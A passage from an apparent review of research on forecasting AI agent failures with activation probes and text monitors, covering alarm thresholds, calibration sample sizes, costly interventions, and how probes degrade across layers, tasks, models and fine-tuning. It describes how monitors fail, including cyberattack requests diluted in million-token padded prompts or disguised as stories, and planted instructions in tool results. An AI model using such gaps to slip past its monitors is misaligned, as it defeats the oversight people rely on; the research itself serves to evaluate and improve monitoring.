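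The timing of a forecast should depend only on what is known at that point. Some studies test a monitor a quarter of the way through a run, but that point can't be identified until the run is over. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one published monitor and found an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% mark, compared with 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered a similar amount of the run. The run's final length alone gave 0.614, so the 25% mark had probably revealed how long the run would be.

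A study that claims activations work better should also compare the probe with a classifier given the same text and with the model's own confidence. In experiments by Kirin and by Miglani and colleagues, these alternatives separated good attempts from bad ones about as well as the probe did. A study that finds no signal should report the smallest effect it could have detected, as the coding-agent study did for Laguna.

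## Thresholds, false alarms and the value of stopping a run

To use a probe's score, someone has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm and decide what to do when the alarm goes off. Either choice can make a good forecast useless. A threshold strict enough to prevent false alarms may miss most failures, and stopping or correcting a run may do more damage than the failure would have.

### Setting a threshold on healthy runs

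Developers usually set the threshold as in PREWARN, by applying a false-alarm budget to a calibration set of healthy runs not used to train the monitor. This step requires no examples of failure, which helps when failures are rare.

A run raises an alarm if any of its scores exceeds the threshold, so only its highest score matters. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) therefore record the highest score of each healthy run and set the threshold so that few of these scores exceed it.

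Applying the false-alarm budget to each score rather than each run turns a 5% rate per check into about 40% per run over ten independent checks. Staying at 5% per run would require a rate of about 0.5% per check. Gao points out that if the checks are not independent, the rate per run can be anywhere from 5%, when the false alarms always occur in the same runs, to 50%, when no run has more than one. A threshold based on each run's highest score keeps the rate at 5% per run however the checks are related.

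Even with a high threshold, a monitor can raise several warnings in a single run. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a probe on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images. In failed runs, the probe distinguished the last 15 steps before the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. They set the threshold above 95% of the scores from undisturbed runs and required two high scores in a row for a warning. The monitor still raised an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run. Some may have been justified, because the robot failed 43 of 100 undisturbed runs without any monitor.

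A model's stated probability of success still needs calibration. Sadhuka and colleagues had a language model estimate an agent's chance of success after every step, and stopped the run if the estimate fell below 40%. They treated this as a monitor with a false-alarm budget of 40%, but on questions that require combining facts from several articles, it stopped 60% of the successful runs. Setting the threshold from the maxima reduced false alarms to 12%, but detection fell from 84% to 36%.

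The paper's own method, e-valuator, kept false alarms at 31% and caught 78% of failures. It uses the same estimates, but at each step a logistic regression calculates how much more likely the whole sequence so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one, and this ratio is the score. Calibration can keep false alarms within a set limit, but the detection rate depends on how well the score separates failures from successes.

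### Why a 5% budget takes 59 healthy cases

A calibration set is only a sample, so the real false-alarm rate may be higher than the rate in the sample. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of guarantee.

The weaker guarantee keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget on average over all the calibration sets that developers might have drawn. With n healthy runs, of which k raise an alarm, a 5% budget requires

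(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.05.

If no healthy run raises an alarm, 19 runs are enough. But a particular calibration set may give a threshold that is too low. Huang and colleagues note that the 10% budget of their monitor, PrefixGuard, holds only on average across calibration sets.

The stronger guarantee limits the chance of getting a bad threshold. Suppose developers set the threshold at the highest score among m healthy cases, and let t be the score that exactly 5% of all healthy cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if it falls below t, which can happen only if none of the m cases scored above t. Each case has a 95% chance of staying at or below t, so for independent cases the chance that all of them do is 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident in the threshold, developers need

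0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

Keeping false alarms within a 5% budget with 95% confidence requires at least 59 healthy cases. With only 19, the chance of setting the threshold too low could be as high as 38%. A 10% budget requires 29 cases and a 1% budget requires 299. The same arithmetic limits the share of successful runs that Ruan and colleagues can certify their cascade will not stop.

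With few healthy cases, the threshold has to be much stricter than the budget suggests. Gao's four calibration sets show how many healthy cases may raise an alarm:

| Healthy cases | Alarms allowed, 5% budget | Alarms allowed, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |
| 69 | 0 | 2 (2.9%) |
| 100 | 1 (1.0%) | 4 (4.0%) |
| 372 | 11 (3.0%) | 27 (7.3%) |

A larger calibration set allows a lower threshold, which catches more failures at the same level of confidence. But the cases must be independent, so 59 runs of the same task are not enough. The cases must also come from the same distribution as the runs the monitor will check.

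### Four monitors with a fixed false-alarm budget

Gao tested whether monitors with high AUROCs remain useful under these rules. The audit covered four settings:

- High-stakes inputs: the monitor recognises requests in which a model's output could cause serious harm.
- Refusals: before the first token of the response, the monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request.
- Planted instructions: in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, the monitor predicts whether an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B will follow an attacker's instruction in a tool result.
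- Web tasks: in ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts before each browser action whether an agent using customer-management software will fail its task.

In each setting, Gao compared a monitor based on the visible text, a probe of the activations, and a combination of the two. The text monitor used word patterns and, in all but the first setting, forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. Gao fixed the thresholds before the final test, with 95% confidence. For the first three settings, the results were:

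| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | Caught, 5% budget | False alarms, 5% budget | Caught, 10% budget | False alarms, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Text | 0.940 | 38% | 0.3% | 67% | 5.0% |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 50% | 1.0% | 65% | 2.0% |
| | Combined | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61% | 4.7% | 74% | 11.8% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 72% | 1.8% | 78% | 8.7% |
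| | Combined | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Planted instructions | Text | 0.786 | 5% | 2.7% | 58% | 20.0% |
| | Activations | 0.803 | 5% | 0.0% | 53% | 18.7% |
| | Combined | 0.799 | 3% | 0.0% | 58% | 20.0% |

Gao had required a detection rate of at least 80% at both budgets, a threshold chosen for this audit rather than a general standard. No monitor reached it at either budget.

Activations improved detection in the first two settings. At the 5% budget, adding them to the text monitor raised detection by 26 percentage points for high-stakes inputs (95% confidence interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points for refusals (8 to 14). At the 10% budget, the gain for refusals was 4 points, and the gain for high-stakes inputs could have been due to chance. The 26-point gain may be partly due to a weak comparison, because the text monitor for high-stakes inputs used only word patterns. In the refusal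 setting, about a fifth of the test requests had also appeared in the training data, but the gain at the 5% budget was still 8 points when these were excluded.

The high-stakes results also show that a large improvement at one threshold can barely change the AUROC. Adding activations raised the AUROC by only 0.017, but at the 5% budget the combined monitor caught 64% of cases, compared with 38% for the text monitor. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

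In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to perform well at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell. Similar training for a 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%, so this kind of training does not reliably help.

### Planted instructions and web tasks

The gap between AUROC and detection was widest for planted instructions. A secondary monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922, higher than any monitor in the table for that setting. It caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% budget and four at the 10% budget.

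The AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts cases. Gao ran the agent ten times on each case and counted a false alarm if any safe attempt exceeded the threshold, which suits a system that may retry a task many times. Of the test cases, 75 included a safe attempt, 38 included an unsafe one, and 31 included both. When Gao recalculated the results with one attempt per case and false alarms limited to 5%, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases and the combined monitor caught 2. These numbers are too small to establish which monitor is better, but they show how much the detection rate depends on what counts as one case.

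Calibration also failed at the 10% budget. The calibration cases gave Gao 95% confidence that the probe's false-alarm rate was below 8.9%, but the rate on the test cases was 18.7%. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of so many false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The test tasks therefore probably differed from the calibration tasks in some way that affected the scores.

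At the 5% false-alarm budget, every correct alarm and both of the text monitor's false alarms occurred in tasks that used the chat program Slack. The text monitor's false-alarm rate was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. A monitor that stays within its budget overall may still give some users many more false alarms than others.

For web tasks, the probe's AUROC was 0.874, but the calibration set contained only 23 independent healthy cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget. Gao therefore set no threshold, and the monitor never raised an alarm. There were plenty of recorded actions (2,237 in the test set alone), but many came from variations of the same task and so cannot count as independent cases.

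The audit shows that a monitor with an AUROC of 0.9 or more can have a detection rate anywhere from zero to over 70% at a strict threshold. It doesn't show that activation monitors fail in general, because the planted-instruction and web tests each used one layer of one small model, and the planted-instruction test had 38 unsafe cases instead of the 40 Gao had planned for.

### Interventions that lower the success rate

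A correct alarm is useful only if the response to it helps. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues tested this in *The Intervention Paradox* (2026) with a critic, a small language model that reads an agent's run and predicts whether the run will fail. On new tasks, the critic's AUROC was 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure was above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The software could intervene up to three times per run.

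The table gives each agent's success rate alone and with whichever version of the intervention worked best:

| Tasks | Agent | Alone | Best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions using several articles) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% |
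| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

Interventions can rescue a run that would have failed or ruin one that would have succeeded. With p for the agent's failure rate, R for the share of failures that the intervention rescues, and D for the share of successes that it ruins,

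change in success rate = p × R − (1 − p) × D.

This is positive only if p is greater than D / (R + D). In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on 50 household tasks, R was about 12% and D about 56%, so intervening would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, for which the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. At a failure rate of 50%, the same R and D would give a loss of 22 points.

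Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before using such a critic. A pilot this small gives only a rough estimate of D if the agent rarely succeeds. The reported rates match 150 runs with 16 successes, 9 of which became failures, so the true value of D could plausibly be from 30% to 80%.

Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded almost immediately. After the software undid a correct first step, the agent often abandoned the right answer and began an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions. Interventions timed by the critic also did little better than randomly timed ones. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the agent succeeded in 51% of runs when the critic triggered the interventions and 49% when they came at random equally often. It succeeded in 57% without interventions, and no threshold between 0.4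 and 0.9 matched that rate.

A better critic would bring only limited gains. If the software had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success on HotPotQA would have risen by 4 to 8 points. Running every task twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points, but this doubles the computation and requires a reliable way to recognise the better result.

### Stopping runs when tokens are limited

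Stopping a run avoids confusing the agent and frees its remaining tokens for other work. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* examines whether this trade is worthwhile by replaying recorded attempts at software repairs. The replay works as follows:

1. A policy chooses a task that it has not yet solved.
2. The software picks one of the recorded attempts at that task at random and charges its tokens to a fixed budget.
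3. If a monitor stops the attempt after five turns, the software charges only the tokens used up to then, and the task remains unsolved.
4. The process repeats until the budget runs out. The result is the number of different tasks solved.

The main test compared two policies on 250 tasks, using the model Laguna-XS.2. The first took the tasks in turn and stopped a run when a monitor of the visible record predicted failure. The second favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token, with initial estimates based on another model's results, and never stopped a run. The first policy solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the second, depending on the budget, and did no better than taking the tasks in turn without a monitor. Adding the monitor to the second policy made no reliable difference.

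EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues simulated monitors with different within-task AUROCs to find out how accurate a monitor would have to be to help. Adding a monitor to the difficulty-based policy increased the number of solved tasks only once its AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they tested had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55. The required AUROC is probably higher for small budgets because the policy then spends most of its tokens on easy tasks, where few runs fail. For a stronger model on a different set of tasks, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

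These thresholds are specific to the replay. The difficulty-based policy used each task's average token use from the complete recordings, which a developer would not have for new tasks. The monitors' decision also came after five turns, when signals about the run are still weak.

### Later alarms and restarts

A monitor that waits longer can save tokens. The text monitor of Wang and colleagues stays silent for the first 20 steps. With false alarms limited to 5%, it saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of the tokens used by four coding agents, including one whose activations outsiders cannot access. For the agent Qwen3.6-27B, it saved 20.4%, compared with 11.4% for a rule that only counted steps. These false alarms stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, which lowers that agent's success rate by roughly three percentage points.

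Savings like these should be compared with those from skipping problems at random. On competition mathematics, e-valuator kept 86% of the original accuracy with 84% of the tokens. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have used about as many tokens and kept about 84% of the accuracy, so the monitor's advantage was only about two percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also restarted the stopped runs from scratch. With a 25% false-alarm budget, this raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B only from 66.6% to 66.8%, so the new attempts succeeded about as often as the stopped runs would have if they had continued. This would happen if the alarms mainly identified hard tasks.

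Success rose to 71.8% when the new run could see the stopped run's code changes and decide whether to use them. The new run did not see the earlier reasoning, because summaries of it tended to lead the agent back to the same mistakes. The improvement seems to come from reusing partly finished work and not from the forecast alone. With a 10% budget, restarts raised the success of three open models by 3 to 4 points but used 21% to 37% more tokens.

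### Cheap and costly responses

Schirmer and colleagues list three possible responses to an alarm: stopping the model, consulting a stronger checker and asking a person. To compare them, let L be the loss that a response prevents when the alarm is right, and C the cost of the same response when the alarm is false. Responding is worthwhile if

share of alarms that are true > C / (C + L).

If interrupting a healthy run does as much harm as catching a failure prevents, more than half of the alarms must be true for stopping to be worthwhile. If the response does only a hundredth of the harm it can prevent, 1% is enough.

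A second check can make a disruptive response, such as stopping a run, easier to justify. The monitor described earlier catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of the other runs, so if 1% of 10,000 runs fail, it raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. Suppose a slower checker with the same two rates examines only those 585 runs. If its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, it confirms 81 true alarms and about 25 false ones, so 77% of the remaining alarms are true. In practice, the improvement will be smaller because both monitors will tend to make mistakes on the same unusual runs, but stopping a run is still much easier to justify after the second check than after the first.

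The severity of the failure matters as much as the burden of the response. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem usually requires little more than another attempt. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, warns that agents that act directly can cause financial loss, safety risks or breakdowns in critical processes. If one run in 10,000 would make a ruinous payment, only about one in 560 of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Asking the user to confirm each flagged payment would still be sensible, because it takes a few seconds.

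Developers will also find it hard to measure what share of rare, severe failures a monitor catches. To be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of them, they need to test it on at least 59 independent failures, and it must catch every one. If one run in 10,000 fails in this way, collecting 59 failures would take about 590,000 runs. Developers will usually have to stage the failures instead, and the monitor may score staged failures differently from real ones.

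## How stable the signals are across positions, tasks and models

A probe's weights and threshold are fitted to past runs, so they work only while activations relate to failure as they did in those runs. The brain signals that precede human errors change with the task and sometimes reverse, and the signals a probe relies on can do the same. The relation between activations and failure can even change within a single response.

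### Early and late tokens

When Bulut rebuilt the four-token probe, its pooled AUROC fell from 0.849 after four tokens to 0.586 after 16, where the confidence interval included chance. It was about 0.55 from token 32 onward. The same attempts contributed at every position up to token 128, so short attempts dropping out didn't cause the fall. Bulut attributes the fall to the first activations still containing much information about the problem, including its difficulty, and later activations containing less of it as the model writes.

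A monitor can keep the difficulty forecast by storing the score from the end of the prompt, which takes almost no memory. It can also average the activations over all tokens so far. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) averaged over the first 128 tokens of solutions to competition mathematics problems, and linear probes predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.78. The models differ from Bulut's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Averaging makes a monitor slow to react, because after 1,000 tokens each new token contributes only 0.1% of the average.

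The within-task results for coding agents showed that information about the attempt itself tends to grow during a run. A probe that works well at the start may therefore work poorly on later turns. Ruan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each round, but each probe needs its own training and calibration data, and fewer runs last long enough to provide data for the later rounds. Fewer than half of the 80,036 coding runs in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* lasted at least 20 turns.

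### Layers

How much warning a probe gives can depend on the layer, as the sevenfold difference between the layers of Apertus showed. The best layer also differs between models. De Negri and colleagues tested three models with 32 layers each, and chose layer 15 for Apertus and Llama but layer 5 for Mistral.

A reliable way to choose a probe is to rank the candidates by the share of pre-onset tokens they flag on validation data. For 27 probes, this ranking almost matched the ranking on test data, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.33 for AUROC. Training a linear probe at every layer takes little computation, but this selection method requires someone to mark the onset of each failure in the validation data.

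A probe on a given layer can also work almost perfectly on one kind of text and fail on a slight variation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained to separate simple true statements from false ones were nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning that they gave almost every false statement a higher truth score than the true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. Early layers may mostly encode whether the words belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do even in the false statement "Paris is not in France".

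Bakker and Louizos avoid choosing a layer by joining the activations of all layers into one long vector, g(x), for each text x. They compare it with the vectors of a few hundred reference texts, called anchors, by measuring the angle between them:

angle(x, a) = arccos( g(x)·g(a) / (|g(x)| |g(a)|) ).

The probe takes a list of angles, one per anchor, as input instead of the activation. On the competition mathematics problems, this raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.82. Anchored probes that use a single layer, chosen on validation data, did not consistently do better than the version that uses all layers.

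The extra computation is modest. For Llama-3.1-8B, g has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, so comparing it with 300 anchors takes about 39 million multiplications. A linear probe at one layer takes 4,096. Both are small next to the roughly eight billion the model itself uses per token.

### New kinds of task

PREWARN also tested the probes on prompts from two sources that played no part in training. The frozen probes for Llama and Mistral still flagged nearly every loop, but their alarms usually came after the onset. The table gives the share of flagged loops with an alarm before the onset:

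| Model | Familiar prompts, 5% budget | Familiar prompts, 1% budget | New prompts, threshold from the 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 59% | 18% | 20% |
| Mistral | 26% | 8% | 12% |

De Negri and colleagues set the thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate on the new prompts was below 1%. The early-warning rates on these prompts were close to those on familiar prompts with thresholds set for 1%. Much of the loss may therefore come from thresholds that were too strict for the new prompts, rather than from a weaker signal. Recalibrating with as few as 59 healthy responses from the new source might undo that part of the loss. In Gao's test with planted instructions, false alarms increased instead.

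The adapted probes, which need more computation, lost less. They warned before almost all of the 24 loops that Apertus produced on the new prompts.

Recalibration can't help if the direction that separates failures from successes has changed. Bakker and Louizos cite 2024 work by Hadas Orgad and colleagues among the evidence that probes can degrade on new data even when the model stays the same. Later studies compared the directions themselves. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two probes' weights,

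cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁·w₂ / (|w₁| |w₂|),

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a similarity below 0.5 for most pairs of probes trained on different question sets, and successful transfer only between probes whose directions were aligned. The paper calls these pairs nearly orthogonal, which is generous, since a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

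Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a similar pattern for directions that predict correct answers. The directions from their smaller question sets were mostly perpendicular to each other, except those for cities and notable people. The researchers suggest that some directions capture features of a particular question set that happen to correlate with correct answers. The trivia direction stayed near chance on the GSM8K word problems, no matter how many trivia questions they used to train it.

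Training on a mixture of tasks is more promising. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statements worked well on the other four. But a probe trained on "expectation-inverted lying" scored 0.28 on these statements because it systematically ranked them the wrong way round. An operator could raise this to 0.72 by reversing the scores, but would need labelled examples of the new kind to know to do so. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.

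Mixed training requires labeled examples of every kind of task, including kinds that users may bring only later. Anchors reduce this need somewhat. For probes trained on competition mathematics and tested on GSM8K, Bakker and Louizos report an AUROC of 0.75 with anchors and 0.63 for a standard probe. Anchors did not help detect unsafe responses, where both kinds of probe averaged about 0.78 on a new set of prompts.

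### Very long inputs

A probe can fail on a long prompt even if the relevant words stay the same. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes on short requests, then hid similar requests in prompts padded with code, up to about a million tokens long. Any probe that combines scores over a long agent run faces the same problem.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
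|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token average | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11% | 2% | 13.6% |

The first probe fails because it averages scores over all tokens. Suppose a 900,000-token prompt contains a harmful request of 100 tokens that each score +5, and every other token scores −1. The average is (500 − 899,900) / 900,000, or about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but even tiny weights on hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens can add up to outweigh the request.

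Training on long prompts largely solved the problem but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. A change in the probe's design did nearly as well without any long training data. It computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest:

score = maxₜ ( Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ ), with j running from t − 9 to t,

where vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ its weight. A stretch of ten tokens is short enough that padding elsewhere can't dilute it. The last probe in the table also uses a maximum, and the length of the harmless prompts probably explains its many false alarms.

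Kramár and colleagues also tried sending uncertain cases to a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they referred 8% of prompts to it, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide.

The probe with the ten-token average handled length better, but it still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

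### Conversations that reverse a direction

The meaning of a direction in a model's activations can change during a conversation while the probe stays the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes/no questions. The probe reads the activation at the word "yes" or "no", so it classifies an answer already in the text.

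The researchers first told the model in a prompt that it was "opposite day" and that every answer should be reversed. The probe then scored incorrect answers higher than correct ones. Adding opposite-day examples to the training data made the probe robust to this prompt.

They tested the new probe on two longer conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and one in which the model described spiritual energies and eventually called itself a god. To measure how well the probe separated the answers, they added up the score differences over all questions:

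margin = Σ (score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer).

The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions, mostly about basic science, but became negative within a few turns for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's accuracy also fell from 78% to 0% on questions about spiritual energies, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. A monitor that relied on this probe would therefore have approved false answers on the topic where the model had started to give them.

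The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of the model and small in the 4-billion-parameter version. It was also much weaker after a science fiction story than after a conversation in which the model had played a part. When two sides of a written dialogue argued about consciousness, the scores shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think that the activations follow the role the model is playing.

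Adding opposite-day examples to the training data fixed the probe for that prompt but not for other conversations, so mixed training helps only with the situations it includes. Developers could regularly insert questions with known answers into copies of a conversation and check whether the margin is still positive. This takes extra passes through the model, and the questions have to be about the conversation's topic, because general questions would not have revealed the reversal.

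### Moving a probe to another model

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length, so a probe trained on one runs on the other without modification. When Bakker and Louizos tried this with standard probes, the probes performed at chance. Each model develops its own internal representation during training, so the same position in the vector has a different meaning in each model.

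Anchor texts provide a common reference across models. The new model processes the same texts, and the probe uses the angles between the model's activations for a response and its activations for those texts, instead of the raw activations. This requires no labeled responses from the new model. The researchers tested the method on four models solving competition mathematics problems, each time training a probe on three models and testing it on the fourth. The AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.82 for anchored probes trained and tested on the same model. The transferred probes kept 88% of the advantage over chance (0.28 / 0.32, with chance at 0.50).

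These AUROCs compare solutions to different problems. Problems that are hard for one model are often hard for another, so the signal that transfers may partly reflect problem difficulty. The losses were also larger at a fixed false-alarm rate of 10% than the AUROCs suggest.

On a fifth model, GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred probe scored only 0.52. A probe trained on that model's own activations reached 0.79, so the activations contained information that the transferred probe failed to detect. A developer could not have predicted this failure from the good results on the first four models, and would have discovered it only by labelling some of the new model's solutions, which is the work that transfer is meant to avoid. A few hundred labels would be enough for a rough check, far fewer than the 2,000 training solutions used for each original probe.

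### Stronger models

A probe may find less signal in a stronger model, even after retraining. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues compared 17 models on the assistant tasks of LiveClawBench, using monitors that read the visible record of each run. Within-task AUROC tended to be lower for stronger models, with a correlation of −0.66. It was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest.

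The figures for individual models are uncertain. On average, each had only about 29 tasks with both outcomes, usually from three attempts, and each of those tasks gives two pairs of a failure with a success. If the monitor were guessing, the standard error would be

√(29 × 2 × 4 / 12) / (29 × 2) ≈ 0.076.

The results for the two strongest models are therefore consistent with chance, while the result for the weakest is clearly above it.

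Larger data sets also show weaker prediction for larger models. After ten turns of software repair, the within-task AUROC was 0.64 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.57 for one with 405 billion. In 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed near chance, between 0.49 and 0.50, from the second turn to the twentieth. This may be because weak agents fail in more obvious ways, such as repeating a command that has already produced an error, while strong agents recover from such mistakes and fail for less visible reasons.

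This is only an association, because the models differ in much more than strength. It also comes from visible records rather than activations. The same study probed the activations of only two models, which is too few to show whether activation signals weaken in the same way.

Some forecasts of which questions a model will get wrong seem to improve with model size. Of the six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, had directions that transferred between the most pairs of question sets. In Yeats and colleagues' study of wrong tool calls, larger models also gave somewhat better results. Both studies report pooled AUROCs, so they don't contradict the finding about attempts at the same task. As models get stronger, it might become easier to predict which questions they will get wrong but harder to predict which attempts at the same task will fail.

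### Fine-tuning and compression

Developers often modify a model after training a probe for it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested linear probes on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes classified prompts rather than forecasting errors. Duan left the probes unchanged, applied up to 12 updates to each model, and tested five versions of each probe at six layers, for 2,520 cases in total.

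Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, did so in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the model was also quantized, even though Duan used only small low-rank adapters. About 14% of the probes ended up with an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. The cases are far from independent, because the same few updates and data sets recur.

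The damage depended on what the probe detects. The table covers all updates, including quantization:

| Target of the probe | Cases with a drop of 0.05 or more | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection rate, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 57% | −0.09 | −7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.02 | −10 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.01 | −12 points |
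| Requests that call for refusal | 8% | −0.01 | −3 points |

A developer who checked only the AUROC after an update would miss most of the loss for high-stakes situations.

Further training or particular inputs can weaken the link between a model's activations and its behaviour. In Duan's experiments, however, most of the information was still in the activations, but in a different place. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in the 42 cases tested.

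Retraining requires labelled examples, so Duan also tried a repair without labels. It runs the same texts through the old and the new model and fits a matrix A that converts the new activations back into the old format. With h for the new activation, the old probe then computes

score = σ(w·Ah + b).

Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. A case counted as repaired if the method recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. This criterion was lenient, but typical results were much better than it required. For personal data, the AUROC returned to 0.85–0.86, from 0.86 before the update.

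The repair requires a copy of the old model. Multiplying by A takes thousands of times as many operations as running a linear probe, unless the developer combines A with the probe's weights in advance. The same matrix works for all the probes at a given layer. The developer still needs labelled examples to confirm that the repair worked, and healthy cases from the updated model to reset the threshold.

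## What the human findings imply for monitoring AI models

Researchers who study human error have methods for testing whether a signal forecasts mistakes, and these methods can be applied to any system that makes mistakes, including an AI model. But explanations of human error such as wandering attention and fatigue apply to a language model only if something in the model changes during a task as a person's attention does.

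### Repeating the same item

The flanker task has only four displays, so in 400 trials a person sees each about 100 times. If the person responds correctly to one display 90 times and incorrectly 10 times, the difference must come from the person's state, the preceding trials or chance, because the display was the same each time.

Most studies of AI models vary the question instead, which is why a pooled AUROC may reflect only difficulty.

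Difficulty matters even in the human experiments. In the larger flanker study, 82% of errors fell on hard trials, which made up half of the total. If correct responses were split about evenly between hard and easy trials, an observer who knew only the type of each trial would have an AUROC of

0.82 × 0.5 + ½ × (0.82 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.5) = 0.66.

The first term counts errors on hard trials paired with correct responses on easy ones, and the second counts ties. The researchers removed the effect of trial type before looking for a drift, but a pooled AUROC for a probe does not remove that effect.

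Having a model attempt one task repeatedly is similar to giving a person repeated trials, and early forecasts lose most of their accuracy in such tests. But a person's earlier trials can affect later ones, whereas a model starts each separate attempt from the same prompt. One long text in which the model repeats the same easy step many times is a closer match to a human session.

### What a brain recording adds and a probe does not

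A person's brain state can vary even when the display stays the same. Suppose every trial shows the same display, and a person is inattentive on 10% of trials. If they err on half of those trials and on 5% of the rest, their overall error rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 9.5%. An observer who sees only the display can do no better than forecast a 9.5% chance of error every time. With a brain recording that revealed inattention, the observer could forecast 50% on the inattentive trials and 5% on the rest.

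A model has no hidden state of this kind, and Gao gives a short proof of what follows. Let O be everything the model has read and written up to the moment of the forecast, A the activations, and Y whether the run will fail. With fixed weights, the activations are a function of the text:

A = f(O).

Once O is known, A can have only one value, so learning it cannot change the probability of failure. In the notation of information theory,

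I(Y; A | O) = 0,

which means that A provides no information about Y beyond what O provides. It also follows that anyone can rewrite an alarm rule h(A), based on activations, as a rule based on the text, h(f(O)). The best possible text rule is therefore at least as good as the best possible probe.

Three limits keep this result from making probes useless:

- The text O has to include everything the model received. If an observer can't see the developer's instructions or the model's private reasoning, the activations may reveal something the observer lacks.
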